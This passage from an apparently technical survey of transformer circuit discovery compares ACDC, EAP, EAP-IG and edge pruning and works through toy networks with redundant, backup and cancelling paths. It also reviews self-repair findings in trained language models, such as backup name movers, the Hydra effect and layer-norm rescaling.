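*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) turns the search into a training problem. Each switch $i_{uv}$ becomes a mask that can take any value between 0 and 1. A mask of 0.3 gives the receiving component 30% of the clean value and 70% of the corrupted one. Gradient descent adjusts all the masks at the same time, while the model's weights stay fixed. It minimises the KL divergence between the full model and the masked one, plus a penalty that pushes the share of removed edges towards a target. At the end, a cutoff turns every mask into 0 or 1.

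Removing enough edges was difficult with edge masks alone, so Bhaskar and colleagues added a second mask for each component that can switch off all its outgoing edges together. The method uses more memory than an ordinary run because each component receives its own mixture of earlier outputs. The program therefore has to store all the earlier outputs separately instead of keeping a single running sum.

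The advantage of edge pruning is that it can be used on large models, such as CodeLlama-13B, a code-writing model with 13 billion parameters and about 3.9 million edges. When evaluating logical expressions, a circuit of 1,041 edges reached 79% accuracy, compared with 82% for the full model. The search took about 35 hours on 32 GPUs.

Edge pruning evaluates each edge while the masks on the other edges are also changing. The gradient for each mask depends on the current values of all the others, so two runs can settle on different circuits. Bhaskar and colleagues ran the method from 12 different random starting points on each of three tasks. Within each task, the circuits were nearly equal in size and faithfulness, but two circuits typically shared only 50% to 70% of their combined edges. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that some edges may be vital and others redundant.

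### The state in which each method judges an edge

Bhaskar and colleagues timed three of the methods with GPT-2 small on the IOI task, using one GPU:

| Method | State in which it judges an edge | Cost | 200 prompts | 100,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Partly pruned, with all earlier deletions in place | One forward pass per edge | 5.2 hours | Too slow to run |
| EAP | Intact, on the clean prompt | Two forward passes and one backward pass for all edges | 21 seconds | 3.4 hours |
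| EAP-IG | Intact, on blends of the clean and corrupted prompts | About $m$ times EAP | Not timed | Not timed |
| Edge pruning | Jointly optimised, with all masks changing together | Thousands of training steps | 46 minutes | 51 minutes |

The circuits in this comparison were about the same size. With 200 prompts, their KL divergence from the full model was 0.25 for edge pruning, 0.92 for ACDC and 3.47 for EAP. Choosing randomly between the two names would give about 0.69, so only edge pruning did better than chance. Syed and colleagues had found EAP better than ACDC on average, but they measured how well each method recovers the edges of circuits found by hand. A circuit can contain most of the expected parts and still fail to reproduce the output, and Hanna and colleagues show that faithfulness has to be measured directly rather than inferred from this overlap.

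To see how much the state matters, suppose a component computes $\min(1, a+b)$, where $a$ and $b$ are both 1 on the clean prompt and both 0 on the corrupted one. Either input alone is enough to produce the full output.

- EAP gives both edges a score of zero. The sum is 2, well inside the flat region.
- ACDC deletes whichever edge it tests first. Only one input then remains, so removing the other edge would change the output, and ACDC keeps it.
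- EAP-IG can find both. If the inputs scale with the blend and $m=5$, the sums are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The slope is 1 at the first two and 0 at the rest, so each edge gets a score of 0.4 in absolute value.
- Edge pruning tends to keep one, since a second edge would count against the sparsity target without improving the match.

EAP-IG works here because blending the prompts weakens both inputs at once. Real activations may not scale with the blend in this way, so EAP-IG is not a general solution.

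ACDC's need to choose between interchangeable edges may explain why it finds different circuits for the same task. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, used it to extract 75 circuits for a copying task from five models, with prompts made of common or rare tokens. The circuits looked specialised for common or rare tokens. But edges found with only one kind of prompt also helped with the others, and the edges shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of circuit performance in all but the smallest model. Even repeated runs with the same kind of prompt produced different circuits. Their explanation is that the model can do without any one of several redundant edges, so small differences in the input determine which ones ACDC keeps.

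### Which causal assumption is at stake

What follows is an argument by analogy with causal graph learning, not an established theorem, and the analogy is only partial.

Circuit discovery does not need observational causal faithfulness, which the PC algorithm needs because it infers edges from independences in data. In a neural network, the architecture determines the edges and their directions, and repeating a forward pass gives the same result. *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference* (2012) suggests that something like strong faithfulness is close to necessary for reliable inference unless the investigator has substantial background knowledge, and circuit researchers have more of this knowledge than researchers in most fields.

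Researchers can also intervene on single edges, which most experimenters cannot do. In the earlier linear example, $X_1$ raises $X_3$ through $X_2$ and lowers it directly by the same amount. Changing $X_1$ leaves $X_3$ unchanged, but changing only the value sent along the direct edge changes $X_3$. Edge-level tests can therefore detect cancellation between paths that leave a component along different edges. They still miss it when they test an edge that feeds into that component. If another component $U$ feeds $X_1$, and $X_3$ is the output, ACDC keeps all three edges between the $X$ variables and then deletes the edge from $U$ to $X_1$, because changing what $U$ sends has no net effect on $X_3$.

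Circuit discovery needs a condition related to interventional faithfulness, which requires an intervention to change everything downstream. Applied literally to a transformer, interventional faithfulness would require almost every component to affect the output noticeably, whereas a circuit is meant to show that most components do not matter. "Matters" can instead be defined by analogy with Zhang and Spirtes's definition of a direct cause. An edge $e$ matters for a task if there is some set $S$ of other edges such that also removing $e$ after removing $S$ changes the metric by more than $\tau$.

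No method tests every set $S$. EAP estimates the effect of $e$ with nothing else removed, and ACDC measures it with the earlier deletions in place. Let $S_e$ be the set of edges already missing when the method judges $e$, and $M(S)$ the metric with the edges in $S$ removed. The assumption is then:

$$\text{if } |M(S\cup\{e\})-M(S)|>\tau \text{ for some } S,\ \text{ then } |M(S_e\cup\{e\})-M(S_e)|>\tau .$$

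The method assumes that a connection that matters in any state will change the metric in the state where the method tests it. The component with two sufficient inputs violates this assumption when the method tests each input in the intact model, because each input matters only when the other is missing. Edge pruning has no single $S_e$, but it similarly assumes that an edge outside a small, accurate circuit does not matter. Duplicates violate that assumption too.

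Conmy and colleagues do not state this assumption, but an appendix to their paper reports that ACDC misses one of two redundant inputs in a toy network.

The condition is also easier to violate than interventional faithfulness because the experimenter inserts a narrower range of values. The guarantees of Chevalley and colleagues assume that interventions can set a variable to any value in its range. A patch inserts only the value from one corrupted prompt, and that value may hardly differ from the clean one.

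The other difference is that most circuit methods measure effects only on the final output, not on every downstream variable. Mueller gives an example of what this can miss in Pythia-70M, a small language model. An earlier study had looked for the parts that let the model continue numbered lists, using sparse features, which are patterns of activity that a second network extracts because they are easier to interpret than neurons. One feature represented the next item in a sequence but had no incoming edges, so the circuit did not explain how the model computes it. Mueller repeated the search with that feature's activation as the metric instead of the model's output, and found a chain of features that detect single numbers, then lists of numbers, then increasing sequences. Mueller recommends keeping at least some connections of this kind, even when the upstream component has little effect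 on the output.

### Why a threshold makes near-cancellation harmful

Causal graph learning uses a threshold because data are noisy. Researchers can lower it as they collect more data, and Chevalley and colleagues point out that a system that satisfies their condition at a threshold of zero also satisfies it at any threshold below its smallest real effect. In circuit discovery, the purpose of the threshold $\tau$ is to discard most edges. Nearly every edge in a network has some tiny effect, so a threshold that low would be of little use, however much computing power is available. Two paths with effects of +1.00 and −0.99 have a net effect of 0.01, which a method with a threshold of 0.05 treats as zero.

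Mueller points out that when several components support the same behaviour, their effects usually add up, so each makes a measurable contribution that single ablations can find. But a measurable effect can still be below the threshold. Suppose ten heads each add 0.04 to the logit difference, and ACDC uses the logit difference with a threshold of 0.05. It will delete all ten, one after another, and lose 0.4 in total. KL divergence reduces this risk because it grows faster the further the output moves from the full model's, so each further deletion in the same direction increases it more than the last.

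### Training does not draw weights at random

The measure-zero defence of faithfulness relies on random, independent coefficients. A network's weights are roughly random and independent before training, but training adjusts them all together to reduce a single measure of error, so each weight's final value depends on what the others do. If one head raises a name's logit too much, training can weaken that head or strengthen another that lowers the same logit.

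However, language models are only partly comparable to the engineered and evolved systems in which Mazaheri and colleagues expect cancellation. Natural selection favours a sea slug whose internal salinity stays constant, which is a form of balance. Language models are trained to predict text accurately, and it is less obvious why that should favour components that cancel or back each other up. Mazaheri and colleagues' argument removes the reason for assuming that violations are rare, but only experiments on trained networks can show how common they are.

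Redundancy also undermines the defence for a reason unrelated to training. In the example with $\min(1, a+b)$, removing either input has exactly zero effect whenever both are at least 1. These cases fill a region of possible values, so they have nonzero probability under most distributions one might draw from. Chevalley and colleagues' theorem does not apply because it covers only linear systems. Most transformers use smoother functions, which would leave a very small effect, but a threshold would treat that effect as zero.

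### Do circuits only describe the intact model?

A circuit researcher could reply that most of these cases are not failures. Hanna and colleagues define a circuit as the minimal subgraph that is faithful to the whole model's behaviour on the task. Under that definition, it is correct to delete a backup component that does nothing on ordinary prompts. On this view, the condition above is too strict because it counts an edge as important if it matters in any damaged state, however artificial. Weinberger similarly argues that a graph of a regulated steam engine rightly leaves out an edge that would matter only if the governor broke.

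The order in which ACDC tests edges helps it handle backup components. It tests the edges into the output first. An idle backup has little effect on the output, so ACDC removes that connection before testing the components that feed the primary component. The backup then cannot compensate during those later tests and hide their effects. The resulting circuit leaves out the backup but can still describe well how the undisturbed model works.

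The reply is weaker when both components are active. Mueller compares two cases in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. If Suzy's rock arrives first, Billy's did not break the bottle, though it would have done so a moment later. Backup heads behave like Billy's rock. If both rocks hit at the same instant, both helped break the bottle, but testing them one at a time suggests that neither made a difference. An accurate description of the intact model should include both components in such a case. In 2024, Mueller knew of no confirmed example of simultaneous causes in a large language model, whereas researchers had already found several backup heads.

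The reply also fits some methods better than others. EAP scores every edge in the intact model, but by the time ACDC reaches the early layers, it may have removed most of the later connections and be testing edges in a heavily damaged network. Bhaskar and colleagues found that removing some edges slightly affected their circuits but not the full model, perhaps because the circuits lacked backups. They advise checking any conclusion drawn from a circuit on the full model, whichever method produced the circuit.

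## Small networks in which one-at-a-time tests give the wrong circuit

A one-at-a-time test can miss a component because of the value the test inserts, earlier removals, or how the test scores the change in output. These reasons are hard to tell apart in a trained model, but in a network of three or four components one can calculate every result by hand. Mueller recommends starting with toy models of this kind, with redundant causes built in, and developing methods that can find those causes.

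Each of the three networks below takes a single number $x$ and outputs a single number $y$, both of which are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt. Noising a component therefore has an effect if it moves $y$ away from 1, and denoising a component has an effect if it moves $y$ away from 0. For ACDC, the score is $|y-1|$, the distance from the full network's output on the clean prompt, and the threshold is 0.5.

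### Two components that each suffice

$$a=x,\qquad b=x,\qquad y=\max(a,b).$$

On the clean prompt, $a$ and $b$ are both 1. Noising $a$ gives $y=\max(0,1)=1$ and noising $b$ gives $y=\max(1,0)=1$, so neither seems to matter. In the corrupted run, both are 0 and restoring either one raises $y$ to 1, so under denoising each seems to matter.

As with $\min(1,a+b)$ earlier, ACDC deletes whichever edge into $y$ it tests first and keeps the other, because the output falls to 0 only when both are cut.

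Conmy and colleagues built a network like this from a one-layer transformer with two attention heads. Its MLP computes $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-a-b)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. For inputs of 0 and 1, this equals $\max(a,b)$. ACDC found one of the two heads. A pruning method that ranks components by gradients found neither, and a method that learns masks found one head along with several unnecessary nodes. Conmy and colleagues write that many easy fixes exist, but that explaining real language models should come first. That priority is more reasonable the rarer such structures are in real models.

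Heimersheim and Nanda compare this case with $y=\min(a,b)$, in which the output needs both components. Noising either one lowers $y$ to 0, and denoising either one alone does nothing, which is the reverse of what happens with $\max$. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, generalize this contrast into a rule about which gates noising and denoising can each recover. The effect sizes are also misleading, because the two separate noising effects add up to 2 with $\min$ and 0 with $\max$, although the output can fall by only 1 in both cases. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) makes the same point about trained models, where backup components suggest that a single ablation can understate or overstate a component's role.

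### A dormant backup

$$p=x,\qquad b=x(1-p),\qquad y=p+b.$$

On the clean prompt, $p$ is 1, which keeps $b$ at 0, so $p$ supplies the whole output. It is the primary component and $b$ is its backup. Noising $p$ sets it to 0, but $b$ then becomes $1\times(1-0)=1$, so the ablation leaves $y$ unchanged at 1.

Noising and denoising $b$ both replace a 0 with a 0, so neither has an effect. EAP also gives $b$ a score of zero, because $b$ has the same value on both prompts. Denoising does find $p$. In the corrupted run $x$ is 0, so $b$ stays at 0 whatever the value of $p$, and restoring $p$ gives $y=1$.

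ACDC also finds $p$, because it cuts edges instead of changing whole components. When it cuts the edge from $p$ to $y$, the output receives a 0 in place of $p$. But $p$ is still 1, and $b$ still receives that 1, so $b$ stays at 0. The output therefore falls to 0, and ACDC keeps the edge. Cutting the edge from $b$ to $y$ has no effect, so ACDC deletes it. When ACDC then tests the edge from $x$ to $p$, $b$ is no longer connected to the output, so cutting that edge lowers $y$ to 0. The final circuit is $x \to p \to y$.

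This result depends on the algorithm working backwards from the output. If it started at the input, it would first test cutting the edge from $x$ to $p$. The cut would activate $b$ and leave $y$ at 1, so the algorithm would delete the edge. After that, $p$ would be 0 on both prompts and $b$ would produce the output. The final circuit would be $x \to b \to y$, whose only intermediate component, $b$, does nothing in the undisturbed network.

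This example is extreme because the backup compensates fully. If the backup compensates for only a fraction $r$ of the loss, so that $b=r\,x(1-p)$, noising $p$ lowers the output from 1 to $r$. Heimersheim and Nanda note that backups in real models seem to compensate only in part, and cite a figure of 0.7. At $r=0.7$ the output drops by 0.3, which is easy to see in a plot of effects but falls below a threshold of 0.5.

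### Cancelling pathways

$$u=x,\qquad c=x,\qquad a=u,\qquad b=u,\qquad y=a-b+c.$$

On the clean prompt, every component is 1. Noising $u$ sets both $a$ and $b$ to 0, which leaves $y$ at $0-0+1=1$. Denoising $u$ in the corrupted run leaves $y$ at $1-1+0=0$, so patching $u$ has no effect on $y$ in either direction. But noising $a$ alone lowers $y$ to 0, and noising $b$ alone raises it to 2.

ACDC starts with the three edges into $y$. Cutting any one of them changes the output by 1, so ACDC keeps all three. It keeps the edges from $u$ to $a$ and from $u$ to $b$ for the same reason. Then it cuts the edge from $x$ to $u$. The output does not change, so ACDC deletes that edge, leaving $u$, $a$ and $b$ connected to the output but not to the input.

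For their circuit on the IOI task, Conmy and colleagues removed every edge that was not on a path from the input. Such edges carry only corrupted values, so removing them does not change the circuit's output. The same step here removes $u$, $a$ and $b$, leaving $x \to c \to y$. This circuit outputs 1, as the full network does, but omits the two strong effects that cancel.

Mueller discusses the same pattern using a story by the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker's survival depends on ducking, and ducking depends on the boulder, but survival does not depend on the boulder, since the hiker would also have survived without it. Similarly, $y$ depends on $a$ and $a$ depends on $u$, but $y$ does not depend on $u$, so this kind of dependence is not transitive.

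Mueller cites two conditions from Joseph Halpern that together guarantee transitivity. The middle component must lie on every path between the other two, and the first component must be able to set the middle one to any of its values. Neither $a$ nor $b$ lies on every path from $u$ to $y$. Mueller expects the same to be true of most neurons and heads in real networks, because so many paths run in parallel.

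The table gives the results for all three networks.

| Network | Component | $y$ after noising (undisturbed: 1) | $y$ after denoising (undisturbed: 0) | ACDC with the distance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two sufficient components | $a$ | 1 | 1 | Keeps it only if tested second |
| | $b$ | 1 | 1 | Keeps it only if tested second |
| Dormant backup | $p$ | 1 | 1 | Keeps it |
| | $b$ | 1 | 0 | Drops it |
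| Cancelling pathways | $u$ | 1 | 0 | Cuts it off from the input |
| | $a$ | 0 | 1 | Keeps its edges until the clean-up |
| | $b$ | 2 | −1 | Keeps its edges until the clean-up |
| | $c$ | 0 | 1 | Keeps it |

### How the metric treats the negative path

The distance score treats rises and falls in $y$ alike. Suppose ACDC instead uses $y$ itself as the score and deletes any edge whose removal lowers $y$ by less than 0.5. In the cancelling network, cutting the edge from $b$ to $y$ raises the output from 1 to 2. This counts as an improvement, so ACDC deletes the edge at any threshold. It keeps $a$ and $c$ because cutting either one lowers the output by 1.

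The signed score also keeps $u$, which the distance score removes. Once $b$ is removed, nothing offsets $a$, so cutting the edge from $x$ to $u$ lowers the output from 2 to 1. The resulting circuit contains $u$, $a$ and $c$, and its output is twice that of the full network.

If $y$ is the logit difference between two tokens, we can measure the effect of each cut by KL divergence. At $y=1$, the favoured token has a probability of 0.73. Cutting the edge from $b$ raises this to 0.88, which gives a divergence of 0.083. Cutting the edge from $a$ or from $c$ lowers the probability from 0.73 to 0.5, which gives a divergence of 0.111. Both values exceed a threshold of 0.05, so ACDC with that threshold keeps all three edges.

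With a threshold of 0.1, ACDC deletes $b$ when it tests the edges in the order $b$, $a$, $c$. KL divergence is smaller for the rise in $y$ than for an equal fall, because the model already assigns that token a high probability. This may partly explain why ACDC found the negative name movers in GPT-2 small only at very low thresholds.

Deleting $b$ also makes the final circuit depend on the order in which ACDC tests $a$ and $c$. The output is now 2, so removing either one brings it back to 1, which ACDC treats as an improvement. It therefore keeps only $c$ if the order is $b$, $a$, $c$, and only $a$ if the order is $b$, $c$, $a$. Both circuits match the full network's output exactly.

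Conmy and colleagues met a similar problem with a real model. They ran an early version of ACDC that maximised the logit difference on the IOI task. In a single run, the pruned network's logit difference ranged from 1.5 to 5.0, compared with about 3.55 for the IOI circuit. If ACDC instead rewarded closeness to the full model, it would delete a component when the pruned network's logit difference was above the full model's and keep the same component when it was below. They also tried deleting edges whose removal changed the logit difference only slightly in either direction. This keeps $b$ in the toy network, but on the IOI task it recovered the known circuit less well than the plain logit difference did. They concluded that KL divergence was the least flawed of the metrics they tried.

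### Overdetermination and preemption

Ablation is a version of what lawyers call the but-for test, used to judge whether an outcome would have occurred without its supposed cause. The philosopher David Lewis built a theory of causation on this idea in 1973, and Mueller argues that interpretability researchers take the theory for granted and often ignore its known problems. Philosophers have long known of two kinds of case in which the test fails, and the first two toy networks are examples.

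Overdetermination occurs when several causes act together and each would have been enough on its own. In *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, Halpern (2015) describes a forest fire that starts when lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match. If either is enough, the equation for the fire is $\max(\text{lightning},\text{match})$, the same as in the first network.

*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) defines preemption as a case where two routes could each have produced the outcome, but only one operates and something prevents the other from doing so. For example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock reaches it just before Billy's. In Halpern's model, Billy's rock hits only if he throws and Suzy's rock does not hit, and the bottle shatters if either rock hits. These are the equations of the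 backup network if $x$ stands for both throws, $p$ for Suzy's hit and $b$ for Billy's.

The but-for test removes one event and lets everything else proceed. In the forest fire, removing one cause makes no difference because the other is already at work. In the rock-throwing case, removing Suzy's hit lets Billy's rock hit instead. Dyrkolbotn (2017) writes in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* that it is hard to see how the test could be wrong when it identifies a cause, but that it identifies too few causes. Similarly, when a component is ablated, a change in the output is much better evidence that the component matters than no change is that it doesn't.

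Lewis's treatment of preemption helps explain why cutting an edge can work when ablating a component does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) illustrates it with two assassins who aim at a dictator. The second holds fire on seeing the first pull the trigger. If the first had not fired, the second would have, and the dictator would still have died. But once the first bullet is in the air, the second assassin has already stood down, so the death depends on the bullet. Cutting the edge from $p$ to $y$ is like stopping the bullet in mid-air, because $p$ still suppresses $b$.

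Halpern's definition generalizes this idea. Roughly, an event is a cause if changing it would change the outcome while some set of other variables stays frozen at its actual values. If $b$ stays frozen at 0, setting $p$ to 0 lowers $y$ to 0, so $p$ is a cause. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (2026) applies this definition to neural networks and explains that freezing stops other variables from masking or compensating for the change. Billy's throw is not a cause, because freezing other variables at their actual values never makes the outcome depend on it. ACDC's circuit for the backup network is consistent with this definition.

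In the first network, freezing either component at its actual value does not reveal the other as a cause. With $b$ held at its actual value of 1, the output stays at 1 whatever $a$ does. Halpern's definition therefore treats $a$ and $b$ together as the cause, and each alone as only part of it. Earlier versions of the definition allowed setting $b$ to its counterfactual value of 0, so they counted each component as a cause. ACDC in effect applies this more permissive test only to the second edge it tests.

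The definitions differ more when the contributions are unequal. In Dyrkolbotn's example, Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison and Julie gives him a full one. If Julie could have given him none, Halpern's definition does not count Jane's dose as even part of the cause. Dyrkolbotn objects that Jane still contributed. The same question arises for a network with $y=\min(1,a+b)$, $a=0.5$ and $b=1$. Noising $a$ has no effect and noising $b$ lowers $y$ to 0.5, so with a threshold below 0.5 ACDC keeps $b$ and drops $a$ in either order. Dropping $a$ is a mistake only if a circuit should include everything that contributed to the output, even parts that weren't needed to produce it.

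Mueller thinks preemption is easier to detect than overdetermination, because researchers can ablate the components they have found and check whether others start to matter. With overdetermination, single ablations may not find any component to start from. Mueller also writes that simple ablations would find the preempting cause and miss only the backup. That is true if the backup compensates only partly, or if the researcher cuts only the direct edge to the output, but in the toy network, noising all of $p$ misses both the preempting cause and the backup.

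Mueller suggests that some kinds of behaviour may be more redundant than others, in which case the search would systematically miss certain mechanisms more often. This would be a problem even if missing a few components were acceptable to keep the search manageable. Lewis set overdetermination aside because people have no clear intuitions about it, and he thought it relatively rare. Mueller argues that redundancy is common in neural networks, citing researchers' ability to prune or compress many models with little loss of performance. That shows that models have spare capacity, but not that they contain interchangeable components like $a$ and $b$.

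### Intervention, order and metric

In the network with two sufficient components, noising fails because of the intervention, not the metric. The output stays at exactly 1 when either component is ablated alone, so no metric computed from the output could detect a change. Denoising identifies both components. ACDC keeps only one of the two in either test order, and the order determines which one.

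In the backup network, noising all of $p$ is again the wrong intervention. Cutting the edge from $p$ to the output, or denoising $p$, solves the problem. The order of the tests matters more here than in the other networks because it determines whether ACDC returns the primary component or the backup.

Finding $b$ requires either disabling $p$ first or giving $b$ a value it has on neither prompt. Mueller suggests injecting high activations into inactive components, and setting $b$ to 1 in the corrupted run does raise $y$ to 1. But a component that never becomes active on the task could also pass this test if its output happened to push the logits in the right direction.

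In the cancelling network, ACDC wrongly deletes $b$ if it uses the signed metric, or if it uses KL divergence with too high a threshold. Under KL divergence, the order of the tests matters only after ACDC has deleted $b$. ACDC fails to detect $u$ because the intervention changes both paths together, which leaves $y$ unchanged. With the signed metric, ACDC keeps $u$, but only because it has already deleted one of the two paths by mistake.

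## Self-repair in trained language models

Two of the three toy networks, the dormant backup and the cancelling pathways, have close counterparts in trained transformers. Both can produce self-repair, in which later components partly compensate for an ablation.

### Name movers and their backups

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup name movers while checking whether they had missed any copies of the name movers in GPT-2 small. They knocked out all three name movers at once and, to their surprise, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then repeated path patching on the damaged model and picked out the eight heads that now had the most direct influence on the logits. Similarly, removing any single MLP after the first did little harm, but removing all of them left the model unable to do the task. This is weaker evidence of backups, because the same thing would happen if each MLP made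 a small contribution and these added up.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the same heads again in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. On their prompts, removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 11%, from 2.57 to 2.29. Removing the eight backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the separate effects added together. This ratio would be 1 if the heads worked independently, so nearly half of the joint damage is an interaction effect, which no set of single ablations can reveal.

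They also tested whether the recovery involves particular heads by removing the name movers while holding the heads they had identified as backups at their outputs from the intact model. The logit difference dropped sharply, so the recovery depends on these heads changing their output. The same backups did not appear when they removed other sets of three heads whose removal did about as much damage, which is evidence against the idea that the backups respond to any disturbance.

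### The Hydra effect

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports something similar to these backups in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, which suggests that they are not limited to one small model and one narrow task. The researchers were trying to automate ablation studies with an algorithm much like ACDC, and this led them to examine how the network changes under repeated ablations. They named the effect after the monster of Greek myth that grew new heads in place of severed ones.

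Their experiment compares two measures of a component's importance. The direct effect is how much the component's own output adds to the logit of a given token, which can be computed because the residual stream is a sum. The total effect is measured by ablating the component, so it also includes the resulting changes in later components. In the Chinchilla model, the direct effect was larger than the total effect for most prompts and layers, although one would expect the total effect to be at least as large, since an ablation can disrupt later components.

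To find out why, McGrath and colleagues took 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as the sport a baseball player played. They used resample ablation on one layer at a time and recorded the direct effect of every later layer before and after. They saw two kinds of response:

- A later attention layer did more. When they ablated the attention heads of layer 18 in one example, those of layer 20 raised the correct token's logit more than before, while the other attention layers hardly changed.
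- Later MLPs did less. Many late MLPs normally lower the logit of the model's favoured token. After the ablation, they lowered it less.

In the middle layers, where repair was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit, which corresponds to $r=0.7$ in the toy backup network. At layer 23 of 32, a linear fit between the removed direct effect and the compensation explained 92% of the variance, and almost all of the compensation at that depth came from the MLPs. Repair was incomplete on average in every layer past the thirteenth, so ablation still gives some signal. But ranking layers by total effect can place a layer that contributes a lot in the intact model below one that contributes less and has no backup.

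### Heads that stop suppressing

The weakening of the late MLPs has a parallel in the IOI circuit. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains what head 10.7, one of the two negative name movers, does on ordinary text. If earlier layers predict a token that has appeared before, the head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers that token's logit. After "All's fair in love and", early components predict "love" again, and suppressing it leaves more probability for "war". When McDougall and colleagues ablated everything about the head except this mechanism, 76.9% of its effect on the model's output remained.

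In the IOI task, ablating the name movers leaves the negative heads with much less to suppress, so they lower the logit for "Mary" less. McDougall and colleagues measured how each later head's contribution to the logit difference changed after the ablation, and found that the two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total recovery.

This part of the recovery is a case of cancelling pathways. A name mover raises the logit directly and lowers it through the negative heads. Ablating the whole head removes both effects, as noising $u$ did in the toy network.

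When the name movers copy a name, the negative heads attend to it more, but the backup heads attend to it less. After the ablation, the backup heads attend to the name again and copy it. McDougall and colleagues could not fully identify the signal that reduces the backup heads' attention. They tested the obvious candidate, the part of the name movers' output that directly raises the logit of "Mary", but deleting only that part left most backup heads nearly unchanged. A single ablation in one well-studied circuit therefore triggers at least two mechanisms.

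### Repair on ordinary text

A circuit for one kind of sentence, or an ablation of an entire layer, might exaggerate the problem. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, therefore ablated individual heads on general text in several model families. For Pythia-1B they used a million tokens of its own training data. They define

$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{logit}-\Delta\text{DE},$$

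where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2-(-0.5)=0.3$. Because each head matters on few tokens, they mostly looked at the 2% of tokens on which its direct effect was largest.

Many heads in the later layers of every model showed some repair, but it was incomplete on average and very noisy. For the same head, repair could be negligible on one token and exceed the original effect on another, so that removing a helpful head improved the prediction. One head in Pythia-410M had large direct effects with no clear relation to the effects of ablating it. Rushing and Nanda doubted that one clean mechanism could explain all these results.

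One of the causes they did find is almost embarrassingly simple. Before the model computes its logits, layer normalisation divides the residual stream by a number $S$ proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the stream makes the stream shorter, so the divisor falls to some $S'$ and every remaining contribution grows. If nothing else responds,

$$\Delta\text{logit}=\left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit}+\frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

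Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15 and the head contributed 0.5 of it. If the divisor falls by 2%, the first term is about $+0.3$ and the second about $-0.51$. The logit drops by 0.21 instead of 0.5, although no component has changed what it does.

In one head of Pythia-160M, the divisor fell on 91% of the selected tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Across many layers, rescaling offset roughly 30% of a head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda treat the 30% as a rough indication because they had to cap each token's percentage between 0 and 100 to get a usable average. They recommend avoiding zero ablation, or freezing the divisor during the experiment.

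The second cause is a small set of opposing neurons in the MLPs. If a head adds $x$ to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting $0.7x$, ablating the head lowers the logit by only $0.3x$. In Llama-7B, the most important of the last layer's 11,008 neurons repaired at least 10% of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases. But the neurons responsible vary from prompt to prompt, so a researcher could not list a head's opposing neurons once and correct for them. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of tokens.

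Rushing and Nanda think incomplete repair is less harmful to circuit discovery than it sounds. A search only has to decide which components belong in the circuit, and a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so even a large fractional error would leave the same ones ranked highest. This argument is reasonable for averages over general text, but less reassuring for the narrow tasks in which people look for circuits. In IOI, removing the three most important heads together reduces the logit difference by only 5% or 11%, depending on the measurement, and Rushing and Nanda warn that repair may be complete on some narrow sets of prompts.

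### How strong is an ablation?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) that self-repair has a single explanation. On their account, some components in the intact model already push against a signal in proportion to its strength. Weakening the signal weakens that push, and they argue that this happens without any component taking over when another fails.

An ordinary ablation measures the response at only one strength, so it cannot distinguish a component that switches on at a threshold from one that responds in proportion. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the strength. They asked four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, to judge statements true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In every model, one or two neurons, which the researchers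 call the core, carried between 53% and 57% of the effect on the verdict.

Let $a(x)$ be a core neuron's activation on one statement and $a(x')$ its activation on the partner. With midpoint $m=\tfrac12\big(a(x)+a(x')\big)$ and contrast $\Delta=a(x')-a(x)$, a dose $\lambda$ sets the neuron to

$$a(\lambda)=m-\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\Delta .$$

At $\lambda=1$ the neuron keeps its normal value. At $\lambda=0$ its value is halfway between its values on the two statements, so it carries no information about which one the model was given. At $\lambda=-1$ it takes its value on the partner statement, as in ordinary activation patching.

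Other ablations can be placed on the same scale, since inserting a value $v$ is a dose of $2(m-v)/\Delta$. Suppose a neuron has activation 4 on the true statement and 1 on the false one. Zero ablation is a dose of about $-1.7$ on the true statement, which more than reverses the signal, and $+1.7$ on the false statement, which makes the signal stronger than normal. Mean ablation gives a dose close to zero on average but not for each pair, and the dose of a resample ablation depends on the prompt that supplies the value. These uncontrolled doses could explain some of the noise in earlier studies, though they can't be calculated for Rushing and Nanda's study because its general text had no matched pairs.

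For each later direction $r$ (a neuron or another fixed vector that a component writes into the stream), Ahmad and colleagues measured its contribution $E_r$ to the correct verdict at several doses. To do so, they replaced the direction's activation with its value on the partner statement, keeping the core at the same strength of disturbance, and recorded how far the margin for the right answer fell. They report that

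$$E_r(\lambda)=\text{own}_r+\gamma_r\lambda .$$

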